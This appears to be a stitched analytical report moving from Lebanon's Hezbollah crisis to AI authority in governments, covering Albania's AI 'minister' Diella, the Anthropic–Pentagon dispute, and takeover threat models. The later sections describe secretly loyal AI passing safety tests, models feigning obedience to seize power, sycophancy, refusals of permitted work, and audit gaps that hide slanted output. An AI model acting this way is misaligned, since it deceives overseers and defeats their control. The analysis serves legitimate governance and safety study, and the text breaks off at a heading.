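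The protests were disruptive but much weaker than Hezbollah's action in 2008. Turnout on the first day was lower than Hezbollah had hoped, according to Ya Libnan's *Hezbollah fails to sway Lebanese gov’t over explosives case* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Hezbollah supporters, Lebanese troops face off in Beirut* (2026) put the crowd on the fourth day in the hundreds. The army, which had stood aside in 2008, reopened the roads and guarded government buildings in 2026.

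Hezbollah also held back. Qassem said on 5 December that the movement was in "a defensive posture regarding our existence". He promised to protest "indefinitely", but peacefully and without fighting the army, according to Naharnet's *Qassem vows to continue protests against government decisions* (2026). Nadim Houry, director of the Arab Reform Initiative, a research organization, called the first demonstrations a "controlled eruption of anger". He thought the two sides were heading for a confrontation that neither wanted.

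Salam rejected Qassem's demand that the government reverse the ban of 2 March, and when a picture appeared of a Taif Agreement poster being trampled on, he called the act high treason, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lebanese PM Calls Hezbollah Protesters’ Insult to Taif Agreement ‘High Treason’* (2026).

The case could still stall. The Levant Files' *Lebanon's Dahr al-Baydar Crisis* (2026), an overview of press reports, cites a judicial source who said on 4 December that officials had not agreed on an investigating judge. Berri had suggested choosing someone acceptable to all sides, which would give Hezbollah's allies a say in choosing the judge. The cabinet referred the Beirut port explosion case to the same court in 2020, and political pressure held up that investigation for years.

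### Why decisions outran enforcement

The cabinet made its decisions by vote, but it had to enforce them with a poorly resourced army. The army has an estimated 60,000 to 80,000 soldiers and planned to station about 10,000 of them in the south, but it also has to watch the Syrian border and help police the cities. It has almost no air defences. When Lebanon's currency collapsed after 2019, an ordinary soldier's pay fell from about $800 a month to $100 or less, and many soldiers took second jobs. Qatar and the United States paid supplements to keep soldiers from leaving. Hezbollah, meanwhile, kept paying its fighters in cash.

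Money would not remove the old risk that the army's religiously mixed ranks would split. In February 1984, during the civil war, Nabih Berri, who led the Amal militia, called on Muslim soldiers to disobey the government, and a mostly Shia brigade in west Beirut sided with Amal. In December 2026 he said that he stood with "the youngest soldier in the army all the way up to its commander". That statement may help the government more than Amal's two cabinet seats do, because a Shia soldier who has to clear a road can now tell himself that the country's most senior Shia politician is on his side.

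Clearing roads is still a much smaller task than clearing weapons depots. At Dahr al-Baidar, police had to arrest two men in a vehicle on a public highway. To disarm Hezbollah, soldiers would have to enter the villages and suburbs where its members live, find weapons it has hidden for decades and hold those areas afterwards. The deputy prime minister, Tarek Mitri, has argued that force cannot settle the question of the weapons, and the government has repeatedly ruled out using the army to take them against Hezbollah's will. The calm after 1 December does not prove that fears of civil war were exaggerated, because the government had not tried to disarm Hezbollah by force, the step most likely to start one.

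Critics could answer that a movement has little reason to disarm if the state promises never to force it to. That objection has some merit, and the justice minister, Adel Nassar, accused Hezbollah of trying to make the state choose between enforcing the law and keeping the peace. But the government can still put pressure on the movement by prosecuting people who move weapons, cutting off its funding and replacing officials who help it. These measures are slow, and they make it harder to bring in new weapons but don't remove the existing ones.

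Israel's occupation is Hezbollah's best argument against disarming. Its members can tell Shia villagers that the group would be handing in its weapons while foreign troops stood on their land and Israeli aircraft bombed Lebanon. Israel says it has to act because Lebanon does not. Each side wants the other to move first and, like Burhan and Dagalo in Sudan, neither trusts the other to keep its word.

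Israel's attacks have weakened Hezbollah more than anything the Lebanese army has done. They have also made disarmament look to many Shia like a service to Israel, which is how Qassem describes it. Salam has tried to counter this view by presenting disarmament as fulfilling the Taif Agreement, a promise the Lebanese made to one another in 1989.

The United States welcomed the referral and has pressed Lebanon to go faster, but it has not publicly asked the army to storm Hezbollah's strongholds. In November 2026 the American envoy Mike Waltz urged Hezbollah to disarm "voluntarily" and said the Lebanese army should be central to restoring the country's sovereignty, according to Arab News' *US ambassador presses Hezbollah to disarm 'voluntarily'* (2026). The mandate of the UN force in the south was due to end on 31 December. Naharnet's *Salam* (2026) reports that France was preparing a resolution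 to let the force keep clearing mines and monitoring violations while it withdrew. If the resolution failed, Lebanon would have one fewer independent observer to help prove its progress to Israel and the United States.

### How much of the hold is left?

| Part of Hezbollah's hold | At its strongest | In December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cabinet veto | A third of the seats plus one, with allies | Two ministers of its own and two of Amal's, out of 24 |
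| Legal cover | Ministerial statements recognizing the "resistance" | A ban on all its military activities |
| Allies | Amal and several Christian parties | Amal, which stayed in the cabinet when Hezbollah walked out |
| Influence in state agencies | Friendly officials at the port, the airport and the border | Reduced, but nobody outside can say by how much |
| Weapons | Enough to take west Beirut and fight Israel | Fewer, but enough to go on fighting Israeli troops |
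| Constituency | Almost all the Shia seats in parliament, with Amal | Still large, though polls disagree about its support for the weapons |

Hezbollah has lost its veto and its legal cover, and most of its allies have left it or no longer follow it. Without them it cannot easily block the election of a president, since Hezbollah and Amal alone have too few deputies to deny a quorum. It still has its weapons and its constituency, which is what it had before it entered the cabinet in 2005. But in those years Syria protected it and the state accepted its right to fight, whereas a Hezbollah commander who moves explosives today risks arrest.

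Khatib's judgement was therefore too strong. The cabinet took back much of its authority without amending the constitution or ending the division of offices by religion. The rules that had protected Hezbollah stopped doing so once it had too few ministers. This suggests that its hold depended less on the political system than Khatib thought and more on fear of what it might do.

Khatib could reply that the system did not produce this change. No Lebanese election or court broke Hezbollah's power. Politicians in Beirut dared to use powers they had always had on paper only after Israel killed the group's leaders and Syrian rebels cut its supply line. That reply is fair, and part of the prediction still stands, because there is no sign that Lebanese politics would have reversed Hezbollah's hold by itself. It also means that the gains are fragile. Lebanon's parties bargain over cabinet seats every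 time they form a government, and nothing in the constitution would stop Hezbollah and new allies from winning a blocking third again.

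## What authority do AI systems already have inside governments?

Civil servants and soldiers already use AI systems to write, to advise and sometimes to make decisions. No government is known to have given such a system legal authority of its own, so an official or agency is still legally responsible for the result. The authority a system has in practice is harder to trace, because it depends on how much of the decision is still open when an official sees it.

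### Four levels of delegation

Governments most commonly use AI to draft and summarize text. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants Microsoft's Copilot assistant for three months, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, opened its GenAI.mil platform to about three million military and civilian staff in December 2025. Officials can ignore a draft, but a summary is harder to ignore because a reader who relies on it may not know what it left out.

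At the next level, an AI system recommends and an official decides. In 2025 Elon Musk's cost-cutting team used an AI tool to look for contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The news organization ProPublica found that the tool read only the opening pages of contracts, flagged more than 2,000 of them, and valued some small ones at $34 million each. Staff were supposed to review the list, and ProPublica could trace about two dozen cancellations to it. The Maven Smart System, which had more than 20,000 users by May 2025, analyses images and other intelligence and points out possible targets to American forces.

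Governments have adopted AI tools unevenly in public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) cites an OECD survey of AI systems used in procurement, of which 54 percent helped with planning before a tender, 31 percent with the tender itself, and only 4 percent with operations. Brazil's comptroller general, for example, has a system called Alice that flags possible fraud.

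Some systems produce a complete decision for an official to approve. Since January 2026, companies working for Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, have used AI to review requests for certain treatments in six states. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. The companies earn a share of the money they save Medicare, which gives them a reason to want more refusals.

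The best-documented military example is disputed. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, human approval was a formality in many of those cases.

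Systems that decide alone mostly handle routine claims or threats that move too fast for people to respond. Brazil's social security agency uses software to approve or reject simple benefit claims and aimed to automate 55 percent of requests by the end of 2025. The news site Rest of World reported that the software had rejected some people over minor errors. Many warships have Phalanx guns, which can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order for each shot. The American destroyer Gravely used one against a Houthi missile in January 2024.

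Phalanx dates from the 1970s, and its operators switch it on for one narrow task. A system can therefore decide alone and still have very little power. A summarizing tool that thousands of officials rely on may affect many more decisions, even though it formally makes none.

### Diella, the AI minister

Two governments have brought AI systems into their cabinets. The United Arab Emirates announced that its system would be an advisory member from January 2026. Albania called its system a minister.

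Diella started in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians get state documents online. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption".

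President Bajram Begaj did not appoint the AI system Diella the way he appointed human ministers. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reports that Article 3 of the decree naming Rama as prime minister made him directly responsible for Diella, which means he has to answer for its mistakes.

The opposition Democratic Party called the appointment unconstitutional. When Rama brought Diella to parliament, opposition members banged their fists on their desks and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Albania's constitution allows anyone who could be a member of parliament to become a minister, and makes ministers responsible for their own departments. A computer program cannot stand for election, and no court can punish it. The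 objection is therefore strong if Diella is legally a minister. The decree largely avoids it by making Rama responsible, but that would mean Diella is a minister in name only.

More than a year later, there is no public record of Diella awarding or rejecting a tender. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building a new electronic procurement system. Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, the government's own account, says Diella will gather information about bidders from more than 40 public registers, so that companies no longer have to collect the documents themselves. Rama added that Diella was "being prepared" to help with technical specifications, price limits and the evaluation of bids, though people would still make the decisions. At the launch, Diella presented the reform in a video message (24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton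 modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, has set a target of the following autumn, apparently 2027, for bringing AI into procurement (Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*).

The procurement system may not be Diella. In May 2026, Brojka understood that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement, and described Rama's announcement as bordering on public relations. In a later speech, Rama used Diella's name for the new project, so the name may come to cover several programs.

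Amendments to Albania's procurement law from 2024 allow AI to help draft tender documents, support electronic auctions and monitor contracts. They also allow software to freeze a tender automatically after a complaint and unfreeze it later. That would be a real but narrow decision, because a company can lose a contract over a delay. Brojka found that the amendments do not specify which institution is liable when a system goes wrong.

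Prosecutors have been investigating AKSHI, the agency that built Diella. They accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, reported in August 2026 that the agency's director, its deputy director and two owners of technology companies faced charges. Courts had ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in money and property, but nobody had yet been indicted. Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a businessman in 2025 to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. The contract to develop Diella was not among the suspect tenders, so the case is not evidence that anyone tampered with the system.

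If the accusations are true, AKSHI's officials could steer public contracts without a cabinet seat. Diella had a seat but did not steer any contracts. Iraq's finance ministry had a similar problem with the PMF's payroll, where the people who approved the lists of names decided who was paid. In Albania, an AI system would gain effective authority over tenders if officials routinely accepted its specifications and scores, whether or not it had the title of minister.

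### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, never had an official title, but it became important enough for the US government to fight over the terms of its use. The fullest public account of that use is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 and had special versions, called Claude Gov, from March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later, the government's purchasing agency arranged to offer Claude Gov to all three branches.

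Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with a right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance.

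At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over his department. He gave the company three days to agree. When it did not, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise government systems, and barred military contractors from doing business with it. He issued formal designations under two laws on 3 March. Anthropic challenged one in a California district court and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington.

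Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's justification, warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also wrote that the company had asked for an "approval role" in operational decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions to its limits if officials called to ask. An officer would have good reason to object to phoning a supplier during an operation, but Anthropic had offered the calls for exceptions to two prohibitions, not as a check on every operation.

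Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. Lin also held that Anthropic was not an "adversary" under the law in that case, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. The evidence about control also strongly favored Anthropic, which cannot see the Pentagon's prompts and cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivering it. Nor can it enforce its two prohibitions by technical means. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before using it. By the end, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and argued mainly that it could not trust the company.

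On 25 September, the appeals court reached the opposite result under the other law, by two votes to one. It held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains the reasoning. This law covers anyone who might "sabotage" a system or "otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that these words imply bad intent. The majority took "manipulate" to mean only arranging, operating or controlling something skilfully, and held that the test was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a developer's ability to influence how its model behaves can be a security risk even if the developer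 is open about it and means well.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was thinking of "nefarious actors" who use deception. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. Supporters of the Pentagon object to those limits. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a military cannot plan properly if a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

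Each court was right about part of how a developer influences a model. Anthropic cannot access or change a model it has delivered, but it trained that model and will train the next one. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, found that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, which had stricter limits than Claude Gov. Lin saw no sign of malice or negligence, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Still, Anthropic's choices had stopped civil servants from using Claude for part of their work, without anyone at the company having to reject a particular request.

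Such influence matters less when a government can easily switch to another product. "Veto" is an exaggeration, because the Pentagon could look for other suppliers and did. But Trump allowed up to six months for the change, and Hegseth had threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply Claude without limits. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA began using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, in the spring. The influence in dispute belonged to Anthropic, and neither court treated Claude as having political aims of its own.

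On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic has defeated the wider ban and one designation, but the other designation still lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems.

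### How often do officials overrule an AI system?

The most important figure for judging an AI system's effective authority is how often officials reject its recommendations, and governments rarely publish it. In Spain, police used a scoring system called VioGén to estimate the danger to women who reported domestic violence. Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that officers kept the system's score in 95 percent of cases. VioGén was a simpler statistical tool than today's language models, and Spain has since replaced the version Eticas studied, so the rate may not apply elsewhere.

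Even a reliable acceptance rate would be hard to interpret, because officers who accept 95 percent of scores may have checked each one and agreed, or they may have stopped checking. An agency could test this by slipping known errors into the recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. It could also compare later outcomes in cases where officials followed the system with outcomes where they did not.

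The design of the software can also push officials to accept its recommendations. Documents obtained by the campaign group Privacy International in 2024 showed that British immigration officials using one Home Office tool had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation, but not why they accepted one, so accepting was quicker.

Much less is known about military use. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic, its developer, cannot see the scores and does not know how the Pentagon uses the model from day to day. The Pentagon has not published how many of its decisions start with an AI recommendation, or how many of those recommendations its officers reject.

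## How could an AI gain power through a state's institutions?

An AI system would not need a seat in the cabinet to hold power in a state. It would be enough for officials to rely on it for decisions that they no longer checked, or could no longer take back. Researchers have described three ways this could come about:

- **Mediation:** an AI system stands between officials and the information they use to decide.
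- **Dependence:** a state stops needing its citizens' work and taxes, and so has less reason to serve them.
- **Secret loyalty:** someone builds AI systems that covertly obey one person, and the state adopts them.

None of these has happened in full anywhere. The evidence consists of historical comparisons, one small statistical study and reasoning about incentives.

An AI system can have great influence without anyone losing control of it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that handing over decisions does not by itself disempower people permanently. People may still have the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They also insist that every step in a chain of events needs its own evidence, because showing that one step is likely does little to show that the next one is.

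### Mediation

A ruler who cannot read everything needs someone to select the reports, put them in order and draft the replies. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) argues that effective authority gradually moves to whoever does this work, while the ruler keeps the formal authority to decide. Niu illustrates this with three episodes from Chinese imperial history.

In 207 BC Zhao Gao, the chancellor of the Qin dynasty, brought a deer to the emperor and called it a horse. The emperor laughed and asked his officials what it was. Some said a horse, some said a deer and others kept quiet. Zhao Gao later had the officials who had said "deer" prosecuted, and after that nobody dared contradict him. The emperor could still give orders, but he could no longer find out what was true. The historian Sima Qian wrote the story down about a century later, so it may be partly legend.

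Niu compares this with the way companies train language models. People rate the models' answers, and training rewards the ones they like, which can teach a model to agree with a user who is wrong. The comparison is loose, because Zhao Gao frightened other people into silence, whereas a flattering model only gives bad advice. But in both cases the person in charge stops hearing unwelcome facts.

After a major rebellion in the eighth century, the emperors of Tang China wanted to send orders to their regional commanders faster than the civil service could, so they used palace eunuchs as messengers. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first. This let them influence his decisions without forging anything, because a report of famine could not affect his decision to approve a military campaign if it reached him afterward. Many AI tools now make a similar selection when they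 search an archive, pick a handful of documents and summarize them. An official who reads the summary usually cannot see which documents the software left out, or why.

In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of chief minister to keep all executive power for himself. But no emperor could answer every report alone, so the court came to rely on a Grand Secretariat, whose members attached a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could approve the reply in red ink or write his own. According to the dynasty's official history, the emperor approved whatever the secretaries proposed.

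Niu thinks officials who receive AI drafts are in the Ming emperors' position. They can approve a draft in a moment, but rejecting it means going back to the records and redoing the work. An official who overrules the system and is wrong also takes all the blame, whereas one who followed it can point to its good record. Niu chose the three dynasties because each isolates one technique. These cases show that mediation can shift power, but not how often it does.

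### The verification gap

An AI that acts as an intermediary between officials and their files could gain power because officials sign more than they can check. The same difficulty with verification weakened the Lebanese army's report on Hezbollah's weapons. In a ministry, the problem grows as AI systems produce more drafts than staff can compare with the underlying files.

Suppose, for illustration, that a ministry checks 5 percent of its files at random, and that a check always reveals a slanted file. Each slanted file then has a 95 percent chance of going undetected. The chance that ten slanted files all go undetected is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. With a hundred slanted files, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent.

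Random checks are good at catching a slant that affects many files but poor at catching one that affects a few important ones. If ten files were slanted, the ministry would have to check about 26 percent of all files to bring the chance of missing all ten down to 5 percent. Checking every important file would work better. Either method can fail, though, because an official can read a slanted summary carefully and not notice what is missing from it.

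The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is evidence that officials can stop exercising their judgement when they use a screening system, even one without modern AI. The tax authority used software to pick out possible fraud, and the software treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Case officers could formally review each file, but according to Niu, once the software had flagged a family, officials treated the family as guilty and pursued it for debts. A parliamentary inquiry in 2020 called the result an unprecedented injustice. The case doesn't show that software took power for itself, because people had chosen its criteria.

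### Does digital government hide AI failures?

Niu also tested one consequence of the argument. If digital administrations deal with their failures internally, the public should hear about AI failures less often as a government moves its services online. Niu collected yearly data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. He measured visible failures with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and controversies, and digital administration with the Online Service Index, part of a United Nations survey. Niu compared each country with itself over time, allowed for a steady trend, and used the previous year's index values.

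| What Niu tried to explain | Explained by | Estimate (standard error) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the database recorded any incident that year | Online services | −1.004 (0.498) | 80 observations, 10 countries |
| The same, with a logit model | Online services | −6.337 (3.190) | 48 observations, 6 countries |
| Incidents per million people (log) | Online services | −0.018 (0.124) | 80 observations, 10 countries |
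| Share of workers with AI skills (log) | Education and skills | 0.492 (0.261) | 80 observations, 10 countries |

The index runs from 0 to 1, and by the first estimate a rise of 0.1 went with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. That result is significant only at the 10 percent level. The result from the logit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, is significant at the 5 percent level, but the model leaves out four countries that had either an incident every year or none. Online services had no clear relation to the number of incidents per person. Niu interprets this as a sign that digital government affects whether failures become visible at all, not how many there are once they do.

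The data are more limited than the table suggests. The UN publishes its index only every two years, so 80 yearly observations contain far fewer than 80 independent measurements. The incident database also covers failures by private companies, which a government could hardly hide by putting its services online. Niu says the third result covers only years with a recorded incident, but it has as many observations as the first, so it seems to include the years without one.

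Even with better data of this kind, an administration that hides its failures would have the same clean record as one that has none, a problem Niu acknowledges. Governments with good online services may simply make fewer mistakes.

Niu responds by citing the Dutch scandal and Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically and wrongly demanded repayments from people on welfare. Both countries scored very high on digital government, and both schemes did harm for a long time before the public understood it. But we know about these cases because they were exposed, so we can't infer from them how many other digital administrations have had no known scandal because they work well. The panel is consistent with Niu's argument but supports it only weakly.

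### Who gains from mediation, and what could limit it?

An AI system can mediate decisions without having aims of its own. Zhao Gao wanted power for himself, but a drafter's proposals can become decisions even if the drafter does not want power. A search tool that favours one kind of document, or a training process that rewards confident answers, could slant thousands of decisions in the same direction. Officials would then lose effective authority, but no one would gain it unless a supplier or a minister had chosen the slant. An AI system would govern as Zhao Gao did only if it steered many decisions towards a goal of its own.

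Niu proposes procedural safeguards. For decisions with serious consequences, the system would have to record each document it found but left out, with a standard reason for each. An auditor could then see whether one kind of evidence, such as court rulings that favour the applicant, was routinely missing. Before approving a high-stakes draft, an official would have to ask for more evidence or record their reasons for agreeing. That would correct the bias in the British immigration tool, which required officials to give reasons only when they disagreed with its recommendation.

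Niu would also give an office independent of the system's developers the power to block its release, and would require a written case against each important recommendation. Because these measures take time, Niu expects companies to avoid them if they can, and therefore wants governments to write them into procurement standards and regulation. The measures could also become formalities, since an official in a hurry could have the AI system that wrote a draft also write the reasons for approving it. Checks by people who have not seen the draft would be harder to evade.

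### Dependence

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces their work in the economy, culture and the state. The main statement of it, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), starts from the fact that governments need people. Citizens pay taxes, staff the ministries, serve as soldiers and police, and mostly obey the law without force. Rulers who needed educated workers and willing soldiers had reason to offer schooling and political rights. Dictators need people too, because even secret police can refuse an order.

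AI could end a state's dependence on its citizens step by step. Governments would automate their work to compete with other states and to cut administrative costs. As AI systems took over most jobs, the state would get more of its revenue from AI profits and less from wages. Automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders, and better surveillance would let the authorities stop protests before they grew. AI systems might draft laws so complex that citizens, and even politicians, needed other AI systems to explain them. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored its voters would no longer risk losing their taxes, labour or cooperation.

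A government could respond by taxing AI companies and paying everyone an income. This would prevent poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues expect it to make part of the problem worse. Citizens who had once supported the state with their taxes would depend on its payments, which would give the state economic leverage over them.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already depend little on taxing their citizens. Most of them get their income from oil instead, and they can use it to keep the army and the elite loyal. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how AI could extend this pattern to every industry, because owners of capital would produce wealth by renting AI workers and would have little need for an educated population.

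Oil states are better evidence for a loss of political influence than for a loss of income. Ordinary people in Saudi Arabia and Oman have little say in how they are governed, but their governments spend heavily on jobs and services for citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman.

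Norway is a harder case for the argument because it has a lot of oil and is still a democracy. The usual explanation is that it had strong democratic institutions before it found the oil. If so, the effect of AI revenue would depend on how well a country's institutions worked when the money started arriving. None of these works tests whether revenue from AI would affect governments as oil does. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, so they cannot show what would happen to a state that needed neither.

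### Would all humans lose power, or only most of them?

The post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a detailed criticism on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, accepts that ordinary citizens could lose their influence but doubts that everyone would. Even if nobody earned wages, the income from AI would go to the people who owned companies and other assets. The people running the leading states and AI companies would also stay in charge, as long as the AI systems did what they wanted. They could ask honest AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough of them to agree on how to prevent it.

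On this view, a small group of humans would likely end up very powerful. The critic guesses that a world where AI systems are well aligned and all humans still lose power is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The critic adds that a slow process gives people time to notice and respond, and that handing decisions to AI could be good if the AI is better at making them and has the right motives.

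One of the paper's co-authors argued, in a reply in the discussion of *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a post on the website LessWrong, that even if everyone had a faithful AI representative, the representatives might fail to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. In an arms race, for example, cleverer diplomats might find cleverer ways to commit themselves to threats. The co-author was not sure whether such problems become easier or harder as all sides become more intelligent.

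The critic has the better argument about who would gain. The loss of tax revenue and automated policing would not by themselves transfer power from human leaders to an AI system. The leaders would also have to lose control of the systems they relied on. Who gains matters less to ordinary citizens, who would have lost political influence either way.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that the scenario lacks any real opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways a loss of influence in one area speeds up losses in others, but hardly any ways people react and slow the process down. Jedlička considers this unrealistic because people respond to what they expect a technology to do as well as to what it does. Fear of losing their influence could therefore cause major conflict long before AI had replaced them. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal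 liability for AI agents, likewise predicts that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect it to fail once surveillance and policing no longer depend on people. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing. Strikes and elections are most effective while the government still needs workers and soldiers, so opposition has a much better chance if it forms early than if it waits for the harm to become obvious.

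### Aims and safeguards in the dependence route

Kulveit and colleagues say that gradual disempowerment can happen without any AI system planning to seize power, as long as companies, governments and individuals keep choosing the cheaper or more effective option. The critic agrees that AI systems would not need to seek power, but says they would have to fail to represent human wishes in some lasting way, because otherwise the humans who own and direct them would keep the power.

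The proposed safeguards would use law to keep the state dependent on its people. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting the assets that AI systems may own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and pay for their participation in important sectors. They regard limits on AI mostly as temporary measures. A country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind one that did not, so the limits would need international agreement.

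*Position* proposes a token tax, a levy on the small units of text that language models process, and urges governments to pass it before they lose the incentive to do so. The tax would provide money for citizens, but it would also give the government the kind of risky income described in the oil comparison. Citizens could still lose influence unless the law also limited what the government could do with the money.

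Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, worries that institutions will lose the people who know how to govern. Crises pull experts away from long-term work, and officials get less practice as they leave more decisions to AI. In Sahoo's simulation, it takes 15 to 20 years for human capacity to fall too low to recover. Combining rules that let people contest AI decisions with guaranteed attention for high-impact issues delays this to 25 to 35 years but does not prevent it.

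These figures describe a world with much more advanced AI than today's and depend on Sahoo's assumptions about how its institutions would behave, so they are not a forecast. Sahoo's remedies do not depend on the exact numbers. They include constitutionally protected budgets for long-term work, which only a supermajority could change, and a list of major decisions that humans must deliberate on themselves. This list would slow government on purpose so that officials kept their skills.

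### Secret loyalty

A coup needs people who are willing to take part. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Coups are rare in established democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organization that studies advanced AI, examines how one person or a small group could use AI to stage a coup without needing others to take part.

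Forethought identifies three conditions that would make this easier. Leaders could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them. A few people could have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. Or AI systems could be secretly loyal to one person or group, even against their official task.

The secret version would probably begin inside an AI company. Its chief executive replaces most of the researchers with AI systems that follow instructions, then tells those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation builds it into the one after, and no human employee has to know. The systems pass their safety tests, and the government and the army buy them. The systems then work normally until the executive orders them to act.

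Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until they can act on it, which is some evidence for part of this chain. In April 2025 Forethought described such deception as basic and easy to discover, and thought it would be very hard to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system without anyone noticing. It expected this to change once AI systems did most AI research. That assessment predates much of the recent progress in AI.

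The plot would also need many things to go right. One company would need a large lead over its rivals and over outside auditors, with almost nobody inside it checking how it trained its models. The army would have to automate a large part of its forces and buy the decisive systems from that company, directly or through other suppliers. Forethought also admits that methods for detecting secret loyalties will improve. But these conditions are connected, which makes them more likely to occur together than it seems. A company with a large lead would be the obvious supplier to the army, and it might also be the only organization able to check its own systems.

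### What would have to change for the AI itself to hold power?

In Forethought's scenario, a human faction uses AI systems to take power. The systems don't need aims of their own; they only need to obey the person who secretly controls them. If that person could still command, change and replace them, the systems would not hold power themselves.

For the AI systems to hold power themselves, they would have to be only pretending to obey the plotter. They would need aims that the plotter did not know about and that survived from one generation of systems to the next, and many copies would have to act together. The plotter would also have to lose the means of stopping them, for instance by dismissing the people who could have run the army and the ministries without AI. Forethought briefly considers the possibility that a leader might stage a successful coup with AI systems that only appeared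 loyal, and that the systems might then seize power for themselves.

Armed forces have turned on the rulers who created them, as Sudan's RSF did when it helped remove Omar al-Bashir. But the RSF's commander had his own ambitions and income, and there is no comparable evidence that any AI system has lasting political aims.

### Safeguards against a coup

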